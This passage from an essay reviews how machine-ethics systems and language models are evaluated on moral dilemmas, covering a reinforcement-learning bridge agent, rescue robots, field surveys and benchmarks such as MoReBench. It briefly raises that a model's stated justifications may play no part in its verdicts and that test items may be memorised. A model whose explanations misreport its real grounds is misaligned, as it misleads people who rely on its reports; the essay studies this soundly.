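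A check of this kind could have helped robot A. If A had changed direction twice without completing a rescue, the check could have made it keep its current target until that robot was safe. The designer would still have had to foresee the dithering, because Costantini's method monitors only the conditions that a designer has specified.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) combines explicit moral rules with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying out actions and receiving numerical rewards. Dargasz's agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge over a river. It can knock people off the bridge by colliding with them. People also fall in by accident and soon drown unless the agent rescues them.

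The agent's moral rules link facts to obligations. A person in the water gives it a reason to rescue them, and a person on the bridge gives it a reason not to push them off. When the agent cannot meet both obligations, a ranking of the rules determines which one it follows. It learns the rules and the ranking from a "moral judge". If it passes a drowning person because it has no rule about rescue, the judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and it adds the rule.

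Separate parts of the system then carry out the obligations. A filter can block any move that would push somebody off the bridge. A rescue takes a series of moves, so the agent trains a neural network to perform it. This design treats having an obligation and being able to fulfil it as different problems, a distinction that was unnecessary in the trolley programs.

Dargasz tested a prototype in simulated bridge worlds, including some with random events and one with more states. She compared it with an approach that builds moral and practical goals into the rewards. Her agent learned obligations from feedback and acted on them, though the experiments exposed limitations in the design and implementation.

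The judge in these tests was itself a rule-based program, so the results show that the agent can learn another program's rules and act on them in a simulation. That is a real advance on returning a verdict, but it does not show that the rules are right. Dargasz suggests that an agent which pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning is arguably reasoning soundly, if it has learned to put rescue first. But the water is just as deadly for the person it pushes, so unless the agent can then save both, it has exchanged one life for another. The doctrine of double effect would require a more serious reason than that.

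### When "proof of concept" is a fair reply

Researchers can answer many of these criticisms by pointing out that they never claimed to have built a well-behaved machine. Han and colleagues said this about their probabilistic trolley programs, and Winfield and colleagues call their experiment a "proof of principle". Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* quotes a careful version of the claim, that such a robot can attend to one sort of moral consideration, consequences, which is much less than being able to choose the right action all things considered.

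The reply is fair when the experiment includes the thing whose possibility is in doubt. Winfield and colleagues wanted to know whether a simple robot could predict the consequences of its own and another robot's actions in real time and act on the predictions, and they built one that did. Its 14 failures when two robots were in danger do not undermine that result, and the researchers reported them openly. Pereira and Saptawijaya likewise set out to show that logic programs can express certain moral distinctions, and their programs did not have to operate a real switch to show this.

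That reply is weak when someone cites the same result as a reason to trust a machine. In the aircraft research, Dennis and colleagues want their proofs to contribute to certification, the process by which regulators approve an aircraft for use. They describe the work as preliminary. A verified decision procedure would be useful evidence, but a regulator would still need to know how often the vision software mistakes an occupied field for an empty one, and how the planner assigns its labels.

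People who give this reply also tend to assume that the missing parts are routine engineering that can be added later without affecting the moral part. Dennis's open questions include how to obtain the information needed to begin ethical reasoning and how to reason over sequences of actions. Robot A's difficulties arose from a sequence of actions. It succeeded in every run with one robot in danger, and those runs gave no sign that it would dither between two.

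## Would larger benchmarks remove these limits?

MoralDM's first test used eight dilemmas, GenEth's test had 28 questions, and the robot with two others to rescue made 33 runs. An obvious remedy is a benchmark, a shared collection of test items with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare different systems. Machine ethics had none in 2020. Since then, researchers have tested language models on thousands of moral dilemmas. These programs are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions put in ordinary words. The larger tests help distinguish limits caused by having too few cases from limits that more cases cannot remove.

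### How researchers have evaluated their systems

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) covers 49 papers describing 48 machines, found by searching eight databases and following up related work. It classifies each machine by how its designers evaluated it. Its table has 50 entries because it lists two programs from one paper separately.

| Evaluation | Entries | Examples |
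|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | HERA |
| Informal, such as a few example scenarios | 14 | An early version of the ACORDA trolley programs |
| Test against a standard | 15 | MoralDM, GenEth, the robot that headed others off |
| Proof | 9 | The uncrewed aircraft |
| Test and proof | 1 | A system for self-driving cars |

Half of the entries therefore have no evaluation or only an informal one. Tolmeijer and colleagues write that the share is over half and that the rest are divided about equally between tests and proofs, which does not quite match the table. They class the trolley programs under "face validity", meaning that the researchers report a few results and say they were as expected. They add that it is often unclear how desirable such results are.

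Researchers who did test their systems compared them with ordinary people, experts or the law. The law can supply firm restrictions in some areas, such as warfare, but it does not cover most everyday morality. For example, lying is usually legal, but people would be outraged if a machine constantly deceived them.

Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend benchmarks for particular domains, with typical cases and answers that domain experts agree on. They point out that runaway trolleys are rare and that people largely agree about ordinary situations, so a machine restricted to mundane decisions could be assessed without settling the hard cases. This is a sensible way to get reliable expected answers, but mundane work can produce hard cases without warning, as when a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child.

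Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, also found no agreed way to validate these systems objectively. Researchers were using dilemmas as "whetstones" and had not agreed on which ethical theory suits a domain or which technique suits a theory. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), Nallur analysed selected prominent works, while Tolmeijer and colleagues did the field's only systematic review, so the counts should come from their review.

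Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) still considered evaluation an open question in *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research. They divide the criteria researchers use into computational efficiency, normative ethical performance and descriptive ethical performance, and the evaluation techniques into empirical and formal methods.

### What more cases can fix

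Language models take a dilemma as text, so nobody has to translate it into facts and rules first. The need for that translation limited the older tests. Only 27 per cent of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed processed their input automatically.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, the earliest from 2020. The number of these papers had been doubling about every 14 months. The papers' test sets ranged from eight medical vignettes to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem.

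More cases make a score more precise. If a model gives the expected answer on 85 per cent of 1,000 independent dilemmas, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way, whereas MoralDM's perfect score on eight dilemmas was compatible with a true rate as low as 63 per cent. Large test sets can also rule out crude rival rules, such as the one against killing heavy people, because researchers can vary a man's weight, his position and the available act separately across thousands of stories.

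The number of items can overstate how much a benchmark tests, though, because variants of one story are not independent problems. A model that represents the track connections incorrectly may get most of the variants wrong for that same reason.

### Predicting a judgement and deriving one

A bigger benchmark also has to measure the right thing. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two tasks that researchers often confuse:

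```
predicting: given a question q and a population π,
            find P(j | q, π), the share of π that
            would give each judgement j

deriving:   given a question q and a moral theory T,
            find a judgement j and a valid derivation
            of j from T and the relevant features of q
```

Ned's loop case shows that a system can predict people's moral judgments without deriving a verdict from a principle, and vice versa. A model that predicts that 56 per cent of Hauser's respondents will call Ned's act permissible is exactly right, but it need not contain any moral principle. A program that applies the doctrine of double effect and shows each step to "impermissible" has derived its verdict, although most of those respondents disagree with it. A system could be good at both tasks, but researchers would have to measure each one.

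Kierans and colleagues think that most evaluations measure prediction, and that some present the result as evidence of moral reasoning. Their main example is the use of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about, such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A questionnaire based on it can show that a model treats harm as important, but people who all care about harm can still disagree about pushing the man off the footbridge. A utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means whatever the total, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do.

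Kierans and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and datasets, including the Moral Machine. They asked whether each had a shared vocabulary for moral norms, evaluated the model's reasoning, and tested whether the model could identify the morally relevant features of a case. None did all three. They credited MoralLens, PhilosophyBench and *MoReBench* (2025) with evaluating reasoning, but gave *MoReBench* only partial credit for testing whether models identify relevant features and none for a shared vocabulary.

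The missing vocabulary matters because whether a verdict follows from a theory depends on exactly how the theory is stated. HERA and the event calculus program are both presented as applying double effect, yet they give opposite verdicts when a heavy man stands in front of a rock. A benchmark's designer would have to choose one version of the doctrine before marking either answer wrong. Kierans and colleagues note that each benchmark currently uses its own set of norms, so a model can do well under one version of consequentialism and badly under another. They want experts to build shared representations of the main theories. This would make results comparable, but even a model that derived verdicts perfectly from every theory would not show which theory is right.

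### Marking the reasoning as well as the verdict

*MoReBench* attempts to score how a model reasons without requiring it to reach one correct verdict. In some of its 1,000 scenarios, the model advises a person, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, the model has to act, for instance as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

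Its designers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. For each scenario, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, such as considerations a response should identify or harmful advice it should avoid, and another expert reviewed them. The resulting 23,018 criteria have weights from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A response should score 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive one.

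The printed formula multiplies each weight by its own sign, which makes every weight positive, so a response that met a detrimental criterion would gain points instead of losing them. The designers presumably recorded those criteria the other way round or computed the score differently.

They also checked whether the criteria favour one conclusion. For 30 scenarios, experts wrote high-quality arguments of about 500 words for each of the two choices. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, with no statistically significant difference. That is encouraging, since good arguments for opposite verdicts should score about equally well. But even the experts' arguments scored far below 1, which suggests that the score partly measures how many of the listed items an argument mentions. An argument that examined the two most important considerations in depth would score lower than one that briefly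 mentioned twenty.

At this size, human marking is expensive, so the designers used a language model as the marker. They compared several candidates with human experts on 7,176 judgements about whether a response met a criterion. GPT-5 came first with an F1 score of 77.5, where 100 would mean no missed or false matches. The designers chose the open model GPT-oss-120b, which scored 76.3 and cost $1.91 to run, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5. Both scores come from each marker's worst category of cases, so its overall accuracy may be higher. Adding scenarios will average out random marking errors, but it won't correct a marker that scores a certain style of writing too highly.

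Long responses have more chances to meet criteria, so the designers also report a second score, which is the first multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average number of characters in a response. A model that scores 0.6 with responses averaging 2,000 characters drops to 0.3, while one that scores 0.4 with responses averaging 500 characters rises to 0.8. Kierans and colleagues object that this rewards models for meeting the criteria briefly while showing little of their reasoning.

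The designers tested leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Neither a model's size nor its results on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks predicted how well it did. In a further set of 150 examples covering five ethical theories, the models favored some theories, such as Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. The designers think common training methods may have caused this.

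In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models as moral assistants and split the derivation into two steps. The model first turns an abstract value into a precept for the situation, then decides whether an action satisfies that precept. In one example, a doctor considers helping a terminally ill patient to die. The value of sanctity gives the precept to uphold the sanctity of life, which leads to the conclusion that helping the patient die would violate it.

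GPT-4o and a smaller version of it generated the scenarios and sample reasoning, and people drawn from a pool of eight annotators judged whether the reasoning was sound. The models then had to evaluate this reasoning and write their own. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had the highest overall score, 62.19 out of 100. When it wrote its own reasoning, an automatic marker accepted 97 per cent of its applications of a precept but only 70 per cent of its derivations of one. Seventeen of the 18 models scored higher on applying precepts than on deriving them.

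In logic programs too, the solver applies a precept reliably, but the programmer has to supply it. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the automatic marker agreed with the annotators only 75 per cent of the time. The test also leaves out the moral question that matters most to the doctor, whether sanctity should outweigh the patient's wishes.

Galatolo and colleagues found that larger models generally did better, although in three of the four model families the second-largest beat the largest. *MoReBench* did not find a general advantage for larger models. The two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks, so they don't settle whether larger models reason better about morality.

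### What the designer still decides

In the trolley programs, a programmer chose to state that John was human and on the side track. Somebody who writes the same dilemma in English makes the same choice, mentioning five people, one man and a switch, and leaving out almost everything else about the railway. A language model therefore doesn't have to detect that anything morally important is happening.

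Snoswell and colleagues consider the use of prepared cases the most serious weakness of current evaluations. In their view, researchers who use such cases are doing "99% of the work" for the model. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, only one required models to extract the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information.

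Ten thousand more stories with the facts already selected would not test whether a model can find the relevant facts itself. Suppose a model monitors a railway's radio traffic for a whole shift. At nine o'clock, a foreman mentions that one of his men will be checking the side track. At two, a driver reports that her brakes have failed. To recognize the dilemma, the model has to connect the two messages, and perhaps ask whether the man is still there. Snoswell and colleagues propose using long, uncut records of what working systems receive and do. Designers could build large benchmarks from such records, but somebody would still have to decide which details a competent model should have noticed.

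Adding cases also doesn't change what makes a verdict right. In 52 of the 69 papers, researchers compared the model's verdicts with reference answers, often from paid online workers or experts. A larger survey can show more precisely how many people would permit Ned's act, but not whether they are right.

Snoswell and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask whether a model is reasonable and, except in extreme cases, largely stop looking for one correct answer. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. This standard suits the loop case, where a test that accepted only one verdict would penalise a defensible view. But someone has to set the acceptable range, and whether it should include pushing the man off the footbridge is itself a moral question.

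### Old test items, new wording and doubtful reasons

A language model may also have been trained on the test items, their expected answers and decades of commentary on them, whereas a logic program's solver starts with only the facts and rules in the program. Of the 69 papers, 66 used fixed sets of cases, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. The trolley problem is an especially poor choice because its standard versions appear in so many books and articles.

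*MoReBench* plans to publish 500 scenarios and keep the other 500 private. Models cannot memorise the private scenarios as long as they stay private. Some researchers get a similar advantage by generating new dilemmas at test time. Neither method stops a model from relying on familiar discussions of similar dilemmas, but a model that applies those discussions to a new story has done more than repeat an answer.

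Another difficulty is that a language model's answer may depend on how the question is worded. A solver returns the same result whenever it receives the same facts and rules. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether language models are similarly stable. They wrote four scenarios and gave each one three differently worded questions for each of three ethical approaches (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics). Three small open models each answered all 36 prompts, giving 108 responses. The researchers compared each model's three responses for the same scenario and approach.

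The paper reports contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent. This figure comes from seven conflicts among nine pairs of responses to one deontological scenario, in which someone tells her dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. Some of the overall averages do not match the rows above them, but the rows give conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or 18 per cent. The rate was 25 per cent for deontology, 19 per cent for utilitarianism and 8 per cent for virtue ethics.

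Even these conflicts are not all caused by wording. One version of the question about the mother says that lying violates a universal duty and asks, "Is this morally correct?" Another says that telling the truth puts a rule before the duty to protect her, and asks the same thing. The two versions concern opposite acts and draw attention to different duties, so a thoughtful person might reasonably answer them with a different emphasis. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would need paraphrases that ask about the same act and mention the same considerations. They would also need to ask the model each question several times, because its answers may vary by chance.

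The third new problem is that the reasons a language model gives may have played no part in its verdict. Its explanation is just more generated text, whereas the Footbridge program's trace lists the rules that led it to rule out the push. Snoswell and colleagues found that 33 of the 69 papers asked models for justifications, but none investigated whether these were the real grounds for the verdicts.

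*MoReBench* scores the text that a model produces while working towards an answer, which may be closer to how the model reached that answer than an explanation written afterwards. Some developers keep this text private, so for their models the benchmark generally has to use a generated summary, and a high score then shows that the summary mentions good considerations.

Researchers could test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. Suppose a model's stated reason for forbidding Ned to turn the trolley is that the man's body is needed to stop it. Researchers could put a heavy object behind the man, as in Oscar's case, so that his body is no longer needed. If the verdict stays the same but the stated reason changes, the first reason was probably incomplete. Large benchmarks would help because researchers could repeat the test over hundreds of pairs of cases.

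### A language model to read and a solver to reason

A system could combine the strengths of both approaches by using a language model to translate the story into facts and a solver to apply fixed moral rules to them. Nobody would have to encode each dilemma by hand, and the explanation would be the actual derivation of the verdict from those facts.

The translation would then become the weak point. A language model might include the fact that Jack is heavy and on the side track when translating one telling of the Man-in-front story and omit it when translating another, which would change the 2009 program's verdict. It would also have to encode a collision and the resulting death as either one event or two.

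Nokhiz and colleagues encountered this difficulty when they translated in the other direction, from finished answers into logic. Human annotators and software agents based on Google's Gemini models turned the tested models' responses into formulas, which the researchers compared for contradictions. One worked example combines statements from two responses about the mother with dementia into a formula in which motives and consequences form the basis of the decision exactly when there is an obligation to weigh honesty against harm and consider the long-term effects. The researchers count this as an inconsistency because it equates a description with an obligation. That may be a confusion, but both sides can be true together, so it isn't a logical contradiction. A solver given this formula alone would not have reported a conflict, so the published rates depend partly on what the researchers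 chose to count as inconsistent.

Galatolo and colleagues decided against converting reasoning into formal logic for their benchmark. The conversion requires a clear match between each sentence and a formula, and they doubt that moral reasoning allows this, particularly when someone derives a precept from an abstract value. In a 2024 project, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine prompted language models to extract the salient information from variations of a scenario. Kierans and colleagues raise a related doubt about this method. They consider it effective in controlled settings but say it does not generalise to new situations.

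A fair test of a combined system would score the translation separately from the verdict. Several people could independently write down the facts of each story before seeing any verdict, and researchers could compare their lists with the model's. They could then reword the stories without changing the facts. The solver would return the same verdict if the model gave it the same facts, so researchers could trace any change in the verdict to a particular fact that the model had added, dropped or altered. With thousands of stories, they could estimate how often rewording leads to these errors and which kinds of fact are most affected.
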